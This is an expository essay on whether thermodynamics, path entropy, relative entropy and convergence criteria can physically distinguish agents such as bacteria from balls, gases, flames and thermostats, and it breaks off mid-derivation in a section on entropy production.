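# Can thermodynamics and path probabilities tell agents from other physical processes?

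## The question and the physics needed to ask it

An agent is a system that acts for goals. Human beings are the standard example, but many biologists and philosophers also apply the word to animals, some apply it to bacteria, and engineers apply it to certain machines. Physics has no such category. It describes any system, whether a stonemason or a stone, by the configurations the system can occupy, the probabilities of its possible histories, and the entropy those histories produce. Some physicists, philosophers and students of artificial life have tried to define agency in these terms, so that one could in principle calculate from a physical description of a region whether it contains an agent.

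Physical law governs agents and stones alike. Can a physical description alone tell which is which?

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) contrasts an agent, which makes things happen, with a stone, to which things merely happen. But if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, or at least its probability, there seems to be nothing left for the agent to do. The laws are also the same everywhere, yet volumes of space that contain humans or other agents plainly differ from those that don't. Biehl notes that the volumes without agents are usually far less dangerous. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) poses the problem in terms of events and requires a definition of agency to explain how an act differs from a mere happening.

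Agents might be physically distinguishable from other processes even though both obey the same laws. Ice and liquid water obey the same laws, and physicists tell them apart by how they respond to a push. Agency might likewise be a property of how matter is arranged and how it moves, or it might not be a property of the matter at all. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, assumes that agents break no physical law and concludes that the notion of agency refers to "a manner of description" of events. His example is a gas compressed either by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving a mass of air downhill. The effect on the gas is the same, and anyone who studies only the gas may call either one the agent, because the account leaves out whatever caused the push. Rovelli uses the narrower term "independent agent" for a system, such as a man deciding whether to open a door, whose internal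 dynamics is too complex for us to reconstruct. This definition still depends on what the observer knows, so a better-informed observer could shrink the class of agents just by learning more. A criterion for telling agents from stones would have to avoid this dependence on the observer or justify it.

Biologists still disagree about whether agency is a useful scientific concept. The science writer Philip Ball surveyed the dispute in *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) and cautiously supported the concept. In *Agency in evolutionary biology*, a reply posted that November, Svensson (2026) objected that natural selection already explains the behaviour in question and that the word "agency" adds little.

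### Six test systems

Three familiar systems provide a test for any proposed criterion for agency. A gas released in one corner of a box spreads until it fills the box, and it reaches the same final condition from almost any starting point. A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth, settles at the bottom, and returns there after a nudge. A planet orbits its star more precisely than any animal can follow a path. Nobody considers these systems agents, but under a careless criterion these features could pass for purpose.

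A candle flame is harder to rule out as an agent, because it holds its shape for hours while wax vapour and oxygen stream through it, recovers from a light draught, and goes out without fuel. Most people still wouldn't call it an agent. The essay in Quanta Magazine makes the same point about hurricanes, which are organized, far from equilibrium and sustained by a constant flow of matter and energy, but have no goals.

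Opinion is divided on the thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and switches on the heating when the reading falls below a set value. CLEA's *A Research Story*, from a research group in Brussels, lists thermostats alongside hearts and macrophages (the cells that chase invaders in the body) among systems that achieve goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) follows the philosopher Daniel Nicholson in distinguishing a machine, whose goal an outside observer specifies in advance, from a living organization, which generates its own most primitive goal, to become and remain viable.

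The remaining system, and the positive case, is a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient. It swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles to a random new heading, and swims again. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it drifts toward the richer end. Biehl mentions bacteria alongside humans and animals, and regards simple living organisms as sufficient for the problem. Readers who reserve agency for creatures that deliberate can treat the bacterium as the simplest system for which the question seriously arises.

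### Three demands on a criterion

A criterion has to sort the clear cases correctly, which is harder than it sounds. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines a tradition that counts a system as goal-directed if it reaches a state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl does both, and so does a damped pendulum in gusts of wind. One could accept that they are all goal-directed, but then, as the philosopher Ernest Nagel conceded, the label would fit nearly every process and would not help tell them apart.

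People judge such cases by intuition, but intuition is a poor substitute for a criterion. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of moving patterns in the simulated world Lenia, describes how Francis Heylighen treats goals as attractors, states toward which a system returns, and then restricts the label to systems far from equilibrium because a ball in a bowl does not look goal-directed. The restriction correctly excludes the ball, but it also excludes the Lenia creatures because their world has no explicit energy variable, even though they satisfy many of the classic tests.

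A criterion must also not assume the goal it is meant to find. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early attempt to define purpose from outward behaviour, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call an act purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a phrase they concede is vague. They reasonably count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful and exclude a clock, a roulette wheel and a gun, but their definition depends on someone interpreting the behaviour. Once an analyst has named a final condition, it is routine to measure how reliably a system reaches it. The ball in the bowl reaches the bottom very reliably, but that is no evidence that the goal is the ball's own. Similarly, the thermostat's target of 20 degrees came from whoever set the dial. A criterion should let us calculate a system's goal without first specifying it.

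The verdict also should not depend on an arbitrary choice of description. Every physical description leaves something out, and someone chooses what to omit. Suppose a criterion counts the bacterium as an agent when its position is recorded every second, but not when it is recorded every minute. Unless there is a reason to prefer one interval, the difference in verdict reflects the recording rather than the bacterium. Bedau rejects a similar idea, that a system is goal-directed only relative to human interest in it. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

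One could ask for more than correct classification. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, requires any naturalistic account of agency to locate it causally and to show that it is indispensable to explanation. The second requirement is hard to meet, because a criterion could sort every system correctly and still pick out a property that no explanation needs.

### Configurations, macrostates and paths

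A system's configuration space is the set of all arrangements it can be in, and each arrangement is one point. For the ball, a point is a position on the surface of the bowl. For a gas of $N$ molecules, a point is a list of $N$ positions, or $3N$ numbers. Predicting a planet's motion requires its momentum as well as its position. Physicists call the set of all combinations of position and momentum phase space.

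Nobody tracks $3N$ numbers for a real gas, so physicists use coarse-graining. They group the fine states, or microstates, and describe only the groups. Each group, called a macrostate, contains all the microstates that share the values of some chosen quantities, such as pressure and volume. For example, if we record only which half of a box each of ten gas molecules is in, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible arrangements. If we record only how many molecules are in the left half, these arrangements fall into eleven macrostates of very unequal size. One arrangement has all ten molecules on the left, while 252 have five on each side.

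*Generalized Stat Mech* gives Boltzmann's definition of the entropy of a macrostate $M$ as the logarithm of the number $W(M)$ of microstates in it:

$$S(M) = \log_2 W(M).$$

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The all-left macrostate has entropy 0, and the even split has $\log_2 252 = 7.98$ bits. Randomly moving molecules spend most of their time in macrostates with many microstates, so the gas fills the box and, for any realistic number of molecules, stays spread out.

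These values depend on the grouping as well as on the gas. If we group the same arrangements by the location of one particular molecule, we get two macrostates with 512 arrangements and 9 bits each. Rovelli draws the line between macroscopic and microscopic relative to a set of variables, not by size. The macroscopic variables are those we have access to and whose behaviour we can approximately predict without the rest. The predictability condition gives a reason to prefer some groupings to others, which partly answers the charge that the grouping is arbitrary. It does not settle the matter, and Frigg (2008), in a survey of the foundations of statistical mechanics, lists the justification of coarse-graining among the issues facing Boltzmann's approach.

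A path is one possible history of a system, a sequence of configurations $\gamma = (x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)$ or, in continuous time, a curve. The path law $P(\gamma)$ is the probability distribution over all the paths the system might take. For a planet with a known position and momentum, Newton's laws put all the probability on one curve. For the bacterium, the path law spreads over an enormous number of zigzags. Where the next configuration depends only on the present one, the process is Markovian and the path law is a product of single steps:

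$$P(\gamma) = p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t).$$

### Ten steps of a bead

A bead taking ten steps along a line illustrates the remaining definitions. Each step moves it one place to the right with probability 3/4 or one place to the left with probability 1/4, regardless of earlier steps. We compare it with a bead that moves each way with probability 1/2. The second bead's path law, $Q$, is the passive baseline, which someone always has to choose. It is the path law we suppose would hold if the alleged agent were absent or did nothing.

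There are again 1,024 possible paths, each with probability 1/1,024 under the baseline. Under the biased law $P$, a path with $r$ steps to the right has probability $(3/4)^r(1/4)^{10-r}$. This is 5.6 per cent for ten steps to the right and less than one in a million for ten to the left.

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution $p$ measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

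It is zero when one outcome is certain and $\log_2 n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Path entropy is the same formula applied to a path law, with the sum running over paths. The baseline has a path entropy of $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. For the biased bead, each step contributes

$$-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 = 0.811 \text{ bits},$$

and since the steps are independent the contributions add, to 8.11 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 277. So the biased bead can still take any of its 1,024 paths, but its history is only as uncertain, on average, as a fair draw from 277. In processes where each step depends on the one before, one averages over the states the system visits; *Maximum Caliber Inference and the Stochastic Ising Model* (2016) does this for long Markov chains and obtains a path entropy per step.

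Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_\gamma P(\gamma)\log_2\frac{P(\gamma)}{Q(\gamma)}.$$

For the bead, the ratio inside the logarithm is $3^r/2^{10}$, where $r$ is the number of steps to the right. Ten steps to the right are about 58 times as probable under the biased law as under the baseline, seven right and three left about twice as probable, and five of each about a quarter as probable. The biased bead takes 7.5 steps to the right on average, so the average logarithm is $7.5 \times 1.585 - 10 = 1.89$ bits.

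We can read this number as a measure of evidence. Someone who watches the biased bead without knowing which of the two laws governs it gains, on average, 1.89 bits of evidence for the correct law every ten steps. Each run of ten steps typically multiplies the odds in favour of that law by about 3.7, so getting from even odds to 100 to 1 takes roughly 35 steps. Relative entropy is zero only if the two laws agree, and infinite if $P$ allows a path that $Q$ forbids. It is also asymmetric, and swapping the roles of the two beads gives 2.08 bits.

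The bead's path entropy (8.11 bits) and relative entropy (1.89 bits) are different measurements. They add up to 10 bits only because this baseline gives every path the same probability. If the baseline also went right with probability 3/4, the path entropy would still be 8.11 bits, but the relative entropy would be zero.

Maximum Caliber is a method for inferring path laws from limited data. *Minimal constraints for Maximum Caliber analysis of dissipative steady state systems* (2019) uses "path entropy" for $-\sum p \log (p/g)$, where $g$ is a weighting of the paths. If $g$ is a baseline distribution, as in the version with a reference distribution in *Maximum Caliber* (2017), this quantity is relative entropy with its sign changed, and its value for the bead would be $-1.89$. To avoid confusion, it is better to keep the name for the Shannon entropy of the path law.

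A reference is still useful because the plain path entropy depends on how finely one measures the bead's place. Suppose one measures it twice as finely after each step, and the bead is equally likely to be in either half of its place. Every step then adds one more bit under both laws, so the path entropies rise to 18.11 and 20 bits, while the relative entropy stays at 1.89 bits. For continuous paths, the plain path entropy grows without limit as the measurement gets finer, so *Liouville's Theorem from the Principle of Maximum Caliber in Phase Space* (2016) defines their entropy relative to a reference measure.

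Coarse-graining the record can preserve relative entropy or reduce it, but never increase it. If we record only the bead's final position, the entropies fall to 2.47 bits for the biased bead and 2.71 bits for the baseline. The relative entropy is still 1.89 bits, because the final position determines $r$, and the ratio of probabilities depends only on $r$. But a camera that records each step without its direction produces the same record under both laws, so the relative entropy is zero.

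The two numbers don't depend on which way the bead tends to go, since a bead that steps left with probability 3/4 has the same values. They aren't a sign of purpose either, because a slight tilt of the line would be enough to produce the biased law.

### Thermodynamics on the scale of a single bead

The tilt needed to produce given odds depends on the temperature of the surroundings. For a microscopic bead in water to have 3 to 1 odds of stepping with a force rather than against it, the force must do about $1.1\,kT$ of work per step, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Collisions with water molecules transfer similar amounts of energy to the bead, so it regularly steps against the force.

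The thermodynamics of bulk matter can ignore such jostling. A large cup of tea contains about $10^{25}$ molecules, and the random fluctuations in its energy amount to a few parts in ten trillion, so repeated measurements of heat, work or entropy give practically the same value. In a small system, as *Ensemble and Trajectory Thermodynamics* (2014) points out, the measured quantities vary from one run to the next. Stochastic thermodynamics assigns work, heat and entropy changes to each individual path, rather than applying the old theory to an average over many runs. Its typical subjects, according to the lecture notes *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2017), are small driven systems in a heat bath, such as colloidal particles in laser traps and biomolecules. *Quo vadis, stochastic thermodynamics?* (Korbel, Kolchinsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the 1990s and cites experimental tests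 on trapped particles, single molecules of DNA and RNA, and single-electron transistors.

At this scale, entropy production, the total entropy generated in the system and its surroundings, fluctuates from path to path. Under the second law its average cannot be negative, but it is negative on some paths. Tea never reheats itself by cooling the kitchen, but a bead in water occasionally climbs a step by drawing heat from the water. *On the energetic analysis of autonomous quantum systems* (2022) credits the theory with a way to calculate how probable such paths are.

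Of the test systems, the bacterium, with its molecular machinery, is closest to the systems the theory describes best, and the flame and the planet are far from them. Korbel and colleagues caution that statistical irreversibility is less directly linked to actual dissipation in macroscopic and complex systems. Even for molecular systems, the theory starts from a coarse-graining. According to *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012), each state of a biomolecular system consists of many microstates, and some of the theory's exact relations need a term for the entropy inside a state. The choice of what to record can also matter a good deal. Korbel and colleagues describe experiments in which optical tweezers track a molecular motor's position to the nanometre but don't detect its consumption of ATP, its chemical fuel. The recorded motion then depends on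 its earlier history as well as the present position, and part of the dissipation goes undetected.

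## Convergence on target states in configuration space

The oldest and simplest physical sign of goal-directedness is convergence, in which many starting configurations lead to few final ones. Builders turn scattered bricks and timber into the house on the plan, and a strong chess player reaches checkmate from many different mid-game positions. An observer can test for convergence by following a system's paths, without knowing how the system works inside. But the marble in Bedau's bowl also converges, and it has no goal. Later authors have added measures, conditions and a thermodynamic account of what convergence requires, and the marble is a good test of whether these additions help.

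### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits. The measure requires a preference ordering, which ranks all the possible outcomes, and a way of weighing sets of outcomes, which in a finite space can be simple counting. If $\mu$ is the fraction of the space that a set of outcomes takes up, and the process produces outcome $a$, then

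$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(\{x : x \text{ ranks at least as high as } a\})}.$$

The 1,024 arrangements of the ten gas molecules in a box can be ranked by the number of molecules in the left half. Only one arrangement has all ten on the left, so reaching it counts as 10 bits. Eleven arrangements have at least nine on the left, so reaching nine counts as $\log_2(1{,}024/11) = 6.5$ bits. Reaching an even split counts as only 0.7 bits, because 638 arrangements have at least five on the left.

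Yudkowsky interprets $\mu$ as the probability of doing this well without an optimizer, which makes it a passive baseline. He treats a high score as strong evidence for an optimizer. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that evidence depends on how probable the outcome is under both hypotheses. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Relative entropy avoids this mistake because it compares each path's probability under the two hypotheses.

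An observer can also invent the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. If the molecules end up in a random-looking arrangement, an ordering that ranks this arrangement first again gives the outcome 10 bits of optimization. *Defining optimization* lists this among its difficult cases, since any path could pass for optimization toward its endpoint. Yudkowsky proposes attributing preferences only when they shorten the total description of what happens. The invented preference does not shorten it, because specifying one arrangement out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, as many as the preference saves.

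If the molecules returned to the same arrangement in five separate runs, describing the preference would take 10 bits and save 50. But one could then say that they always go there, just as one can say that a two-headed coin always lands heads, without mentioning a preference. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that no description that leaves out optimization is better. He expects this to hold when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can predict its narrow final outcome. He accepts that the condition depends on what the observer knows, and that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without referring to optimization. The class of optimizers therefore shrinks as the observer learns more, as does Rovelli's class of independent agents.

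The score also depends heavily on the size of the space. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each produce ten million bits. If the bits must all be the same, only two strings out of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ qualify, so a program of a few lines scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization. If the bits must encode a pleasant song, far more strings qualify and the score is lower, although the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the identical bits would be harder to find by blind guessing with a tester that reports only success or failure, and that difficulty for humans is a separate and more complicated quantity. That reply is fair, but it means the score measures outcomes and provides little information about the system that produced them.

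Another commenter makes the same point with a smaller example. A machine that puts an eight-state puzzle into its best state achieves 3 bits in one run and 6 over two, though it is no stronger. Dividing by the number of runs corrects for this, but a machine that reaches the best state once and the second-best state twice then averages $7/3$ bits, even if it almost always reaches the best state and was unlucky in those three runs. A third commenter asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent, since the planets' actual paths have a smaller action (a quantity physicists calculate along a path) than any alternative he could devise. With a suitable ranking of paths, such as one by action, even a planet's orbit can score highly.

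### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how the whole system evolves, without using a preference ordering. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations, the target configuration set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. This definition has an advantage over Yudkowsky's measure because the targets come from the dynamics rather than from an analyst's guess about what something wants. Flint also treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. He imagines builders, materials, food and a power source sealed in one chamber. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day, and the chamber still evolves toward containing a finished house.

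His simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by starting from an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moving it downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. The program still converges if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. The basin is smaller for the code Flint prints than he describes, since he takes it to include every number the computer can represent. With the code's step size of 0.001, positive estimates up to about 15.9 lead to $\sqrt2$, the corresponding negative ones lead to $-\sqrt2$, zero stays at zero, and estimates larger than about 22.4 in either direction grow without limit. Flint himself stresses that every basin has an edge, but finding it takes a calculation even for this eight-line program.

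Under Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and does so again after a push. A tree is also one, because it grows toward full size from a seed or a sapling and can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, even though it keeps the water molecules in a small region, because the target set is the same as the basin and a molecule placed outside would not return. Flint excludes the universe as a whole, or counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is hardly smaller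 than the basin.

Flint also compares optimizing systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of perturbation they withstand and how large. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the ball get past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint sees a continuous gradient from the ball alone to the ball with the robot. He also asks whether the part that optimizes can be distinguished from the part it acts on, which is possible for the robot and the ball but not for the tree. Finally, he asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no comparably small change would redirect a ball on its own. Flint suggests that this last property may point to something like an agent, which means that convergence alone does not.

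A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition merely restates the mathematical notion of an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations is redundant because a perturbed system that stays in the basin converges anyway. The reviewer's more important objection was that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning requirement, the reviewer argued, runaway global warming would count as an optimizer of temperature.

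### Persistence, plasticity and fields

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept that simple physical systems can be goal-directed and use a different criterion for agency. Following Nagel, they identify goal-directedness by persistence (recovery from disturbances) and plasticity (success from different starting points). Their field theory explains both by a larger physical structure, or field, that surrounds and guides the moving thing.

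Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which leaves a dung pile by a roughly straight route and so avoids other beetles that might steal its ball of dung. It uses polarized light from the sky to keep its direction over stones and through grass. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle needs its eyes, nerves and muscles, but they contain no information about which way is away from the pile. An external field, gravity, also guides a rock falling down a well, so Babcock and McShea count the rock as minimally goal-directed.

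They don't regard the rock as an agent, because they think a system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it. A swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current is goal-directed but isn't acting as an agent, whereas a swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children is acting as one, because her own wants direct her muscles. An *E. coli* bacterium has some agency because of its nested structure, which includes a cell wall, cytoplasm, a genome and a flagellum. A hurricane also has some agency once it develops an eye, because its larger rotating winds direct the eye within them.

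Babcock and McShea assign the bacterium more agency when it wanders aimlessly outside a food gradient than when it climbs toward food, because nothing external guides its wandering. They embrace this result, and remark that a bacterium with full agency eventually starves. Their account therefore associates convergence with less agency in the case that most people would use to link the two.

### Samengo's argument from entropy

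Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, restates convergence in terms of entropy. If many initial states lead to one final state, uncertainty about the state falls, as when a football that might be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. Samengo also argues for the converse, that wherever the entropy of a subsystem falls, one can call its narrow range of final values a goal. Identifying a goal this way requires varied starting conditions, so a car's single trip from one place to another is no evidence that it drives itself.

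Her central example is a gas in two chambers with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens a door between the chambers only to let molecules pass from right to left. With ten molecules, the entropy of the gas falls from 10 bits to zero, so the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now holds the 10 bits that specify which chamber each molecule started in, so the total entropy of the gas and demon has not changed. The system therefore converges if we define it as the gas alone, but not if we include the demon.

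Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing boundaries. She says plants grow because we define the plant as the material that grows each spring and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn. Observers make such choices because these help them predict what will happen. For example, it is much easier to suppose that a dog wants to bury its bone than to follow all its neurons. If the demon sometimes stopped working, the hypothesis that the gas wants to shrink would start to give bad predictions, and an observer would need a better one.

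In discussion, one reader objected that the boundary between a cell and its waste isn't arbitrary, because dividing cells pass on the information that keeps cells dividing and their waste does not. She found this interesting and suggested defining agents without reference to an observer's interests, so that the fewest variables and the simplest rules describe what happens next. We can describe what happens next by following the cells but not by following the waste. Another reader doubted that one could speak of entropy without separating microscopic from macroscopic states. She answered that she meant Shannon entropy, which needs only a probability distribution over the chosen variables, such as the position of the ball in the stadium. A third asked whether the world might produce agents with no observer present, and she agreed that the right subsystem exists in nature even if nobody picks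 it out.

These replies concede more than the essay does, because if some boundaries allow simpler and more accurate predictions than others, then physics constrains the choice and we can discover which boundaries work. But convergence still fails as a criterion for agency. A boundary around the gas alone gives excellent predictions as long as the demon keeps working, even though the gas has no goals.

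### What reversible laws allow

The boundary matters because the microscopic laws are reversible. Each microstate of a closed system has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so two different microstates can never merge. In classical mechanics, Liouville's theorem states that a region of phase space keeps its volume as its states evolve. Suppose the laws carry every state in a basin $B$ into a target set $A$ after a time $t$. If $\phi_t$ is the map from each state to its state at that time, and $\mu$ now stands for phase-space volume, then

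$$\mu(B) = \mu(\phi_t(B)) \le \mu(A).$$

The target can't be smaller than the basin.

This is a problem for Flint's definition, which requires optimizing systems to be physically closed. In the sealed chamber with the builders, the microstates in which the house is finished must occupy at least as much phase space as those the builders started from. The bricks end up in a narrower range of arrangements, but the builders' work warms the air, which gives its molecules a wider range of motions. Flint's definition is consistent only if the target fixes some variables and leaves the others free. His opening statement allows this because it refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe", but somebody then has to choose the part.

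A subsystem can converge on a single state even when the overall process is reversible. For example, suppose the subsystem has a value $x$ and its surroundings start at zero. The rule $(x, 0) \to (0, x)$ takes the subsystem to zero from every starting value, but it is reversible because the surroundings then hold $x$.

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) describes three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of a subsystem without lowering the total entropy. The ten gas molecules, which have 10 bits of entropy to remove, can illustrate all three.

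The agent can release waste heat, which raises the entropy of the environment. At room temperature this takes at least $kT\ln 2$, or $2.8 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, per bit, so ten molecules require $2.8 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. Yudkowsky has a similar example in which someone forces a switch of unknown setting into a position that may decide the fate of the world, and gets rid of the one bit by radiating a photon that nobody cares about.

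The second method is to put the entropy into memory, as the demon does. As the agent measures and moves the molecules, the record in its memory grows from zero to 10 bits. No heat has to leave the system at that stage, but the method stops working when the memory is full.

The third method uses information that the agent already has. If $A$ is the agent and $X$ the subsystem, their joint entropy is

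$$H(A,X) = H(A) + H(X) - I(A;X),$$

where the mutual information $I(A;X)$ measures how much either one reveals about the other. Suppose the agent already holds an exact record of the ten molecules. Then $H(A)$, $H(X)$ and $I(A;X)$ are all 10 bits, and so is the total. The agent consults the record and moves every right-hand molecule to the left. Now $H(X)$ and $I(A;X)$ are zero, $H(A)$ is still 10 bits, and the total has not changed. The agent must have acquired the record earlier, though, and as Daniel C points out, one can split the demon's method into copying the information and then using it.

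A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl solely by losing energy as waste heat. Friction turns that energy into random motion in the bowl and the air, and the details of the ball's starting point disappear into that motion. Builders produce waste heat too, but they also measure, remember and consult plans. The subsystem's entropy can fall by the same amount in both cases, so a criterion based only on the size of the fall will not distinguish them.

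### Does algorithmic entropy remove the observer?

Daniel C is also unhappy that Shannon entropy depends on a probability distribution. Entropy should tell us how much a system can do, and the amount of blank memory that a demon has left doesn't change when an onlooker changes his mind about what is in it. He therefore adopts algorithmic entropy, which Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, take from the computer scientist Peter Gács. They divide phase space into cells and assign an entropy to each cell $x$:

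$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2 \pi(x).$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the label of the cell, and $\pi(x)$ is the cell's phase-space volume. If a million molecules are all in the left half of a box, a short program can print "left" a million times. A typical arrangement has no such pattern, so the shortest program that prints it is about a million bits long. The definition doesn't use probabilities. Daniel C concludes that a demon's capacity to do work depends on whether the contents of its memory are compressible, not on anyone's beliefs, since compressing them frees some space.

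Switching to a different universal computer changes $K$ by at most the length of an interpreter that translates between the two computers. Ebtekar and Hutter consider an extremely long interpreter of 12 GiB, or about $10^{11}$ bits. In thermodynamic units, this is less than $10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin, which is negligible for macroscopic systems.

It is less negligible for the systems in dispute. A bacterium has a mass of about a trillionth of a gram, and that much water has an entropy of about $4 \times 10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin, only four times the limit. A realistic interpreter would be far shorter, but even a one-megabyte interpreter has 8 million bits, while the convergence of ten molecules involves only 10 bits. For changes this small, whether the entropy rises or falls could depend on the choice of computer. Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that the laws of nature may favour some computers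 over others, because a machine with a microscopic control head has no room for arbitrary data in its design. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

The choice of cells is a harder problem. The theory needs a coarse-graining in which the sequence of cells is Markovian. This requirement excludes many arbitrary groupings, as Rovelli's predictability condition does. But Ebtekar and Hutter assume that such coarse-grainings exist, and they say it is an open question when a coarse-graining is approximately Markovian.

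Algorithmic entropy does not depend on an observer's beliefs, but someone still has to choose the boundary of the system, which was central to Samengo's argument. The algorithmic entropy falls if the system is the gas alone, but need not fall if the system includes the demon. Complicated targets raise a new difficulty. Suppose a machine always moves a million molecules into the same random-looking pattern of lefts and rights. The Shannon entropy falls by a million bits, because every starting arrangement leads to this pattern. But the pattern has no short program, so the algorithmic entropy of the gas is about as high at the end as at the start. To recognize the pattern as an achievement, we have to include the machine's copy of it in the system.

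### The ball, the gas and the bacterium

If we divide the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area and release the ball from a random one, the uncertainty about its position falls from 10 bits to zero. The ball also returns to the bottom after a nudge. It therefore converges by Flint's definition, by Samengo's, and by Yudkowsky's measure if we rank the patches by depth. All three results depend on friction, which is an odd basis for deciding whether something has a goal. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever and fail for the same reason as the satellite.

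Whether the gas converges on a target depends on how we describe it. Suppose a million molecules start with a random number in the left half, with every number from zero to a million equally likely. If we record only that number, the entropy falls from 19.9 bits to 11.0 as the gas spreads, because the number settles close to half a million from any start. If we record the full arrangement, meaning which half each molecule is in, the entropy of the same process rises from about 721,000 bits to a million, so the gas disperses. The second description is the better choice here because a nearly even split is common among the arrangements, and Flint excludes the universe on similar grounds. But the convergence criterion doesn't itself specify that we should use this description.

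The bacterium converges less sharply than the ball. It drifts toward the sugar but keeps tumbling, so it never settles at one point. Suppose it starts at a random place in a tube and usually ends up in the quarter with the most sugar, where it is equally likely to be at any point. The uncertainty about its position then falls by 2 bits, compared with 10 for the ball.

Several authors respond to cases like the ball by treating goal-directedness or agency as a matter of degree. Flint places the ball at the weak end of a gradient, Babcock and McShea grade both goal-directedness and agency, and *Bridging the Gap* (2025) treats goals as graded. Measuring the degree in bits of convergence puts the ball and the bacterium in the wrong order, because the ball scores higher. Grading is not itself a problem, and a low score for the ball would be acceptable.

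Flint would instead rank the ball and the bacterium by robustness, and a bacterium can get around obstacles that would stop a ball. But a ball survives boiling, freezing and being left alone for a century, any of which could kill a bacterium, and Flint gives no rule for weighing one kind of perturbation against another. Babcock and McShea's scale of agency does place the rock, the bacterium, the beetle and the human being in ascending order, but it ranks them by the depth of their internal structure, not by convergence. *Bridging the Gap* says that goals require a far-from-equilibrium system that gathers reliable information about its environment and uses it to stay viable. The ball meets none of these conditions, so here too conditions other than convergence distinguish it from the bacterium.

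*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) still treats convergence as central but counts only attractors far from equilibrium as goals. This excludes the ball without relying on degrees, but it still includes the candle flame, which stays far from equilibrium while it burns.

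## Entropy production and the direction of time along a path

Heylighen's restriction relies on the phrase "far from equilibrium", which stochastic thermodynamics lets us quantify. At equilibrium, a film of a system's motion is equally plausible played forwards or backwards. Away from equilibrium, a viewer who knows the laws can often tell which way the film is running, and the entropy the system produces measures how strong the evidence for that direction is.

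### Running the bead backwards

Take a path $\gamma = (x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)$ and its reverse $\tilde\gamma = (x_T, \ldots, x_1, x_0)$. For a Markovian system under constant conditions, the entropy production along the path, in units of Boltzmann's constant $k$, is

$$\sigma(\gamma) = \ln\frac{P(\gamma)}{\tilde P(\tilde\gamma)} = \ln\frac{p_0(x_0)}{p_T(x_T)} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln\frac{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)}{p(x_t\mid x_{t+1})}.$$

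Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the distributions over configurations at the beginning and the end, and $\tilde P$ is the path law of a system that starts from $p_T$. The logarithm of $p_0/p_T$ is the change in the system's own entropy. The sum over steps is the entropy that the surroundings gain. (If the configurations include velocities, the reversed path must also flip their signs.)

The sum measures entropy in the surroundings because of a relation that physicists call local detailed balance. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, derives it from three facts. At equilibrium, jumps from $x$ to $y$ happen as often as jumps from $y$ to $x$. The equilibrium probability of a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$. And whatever energy the system loses in a jump goes into the surrounding heat bath as heat $Q$. It follows that

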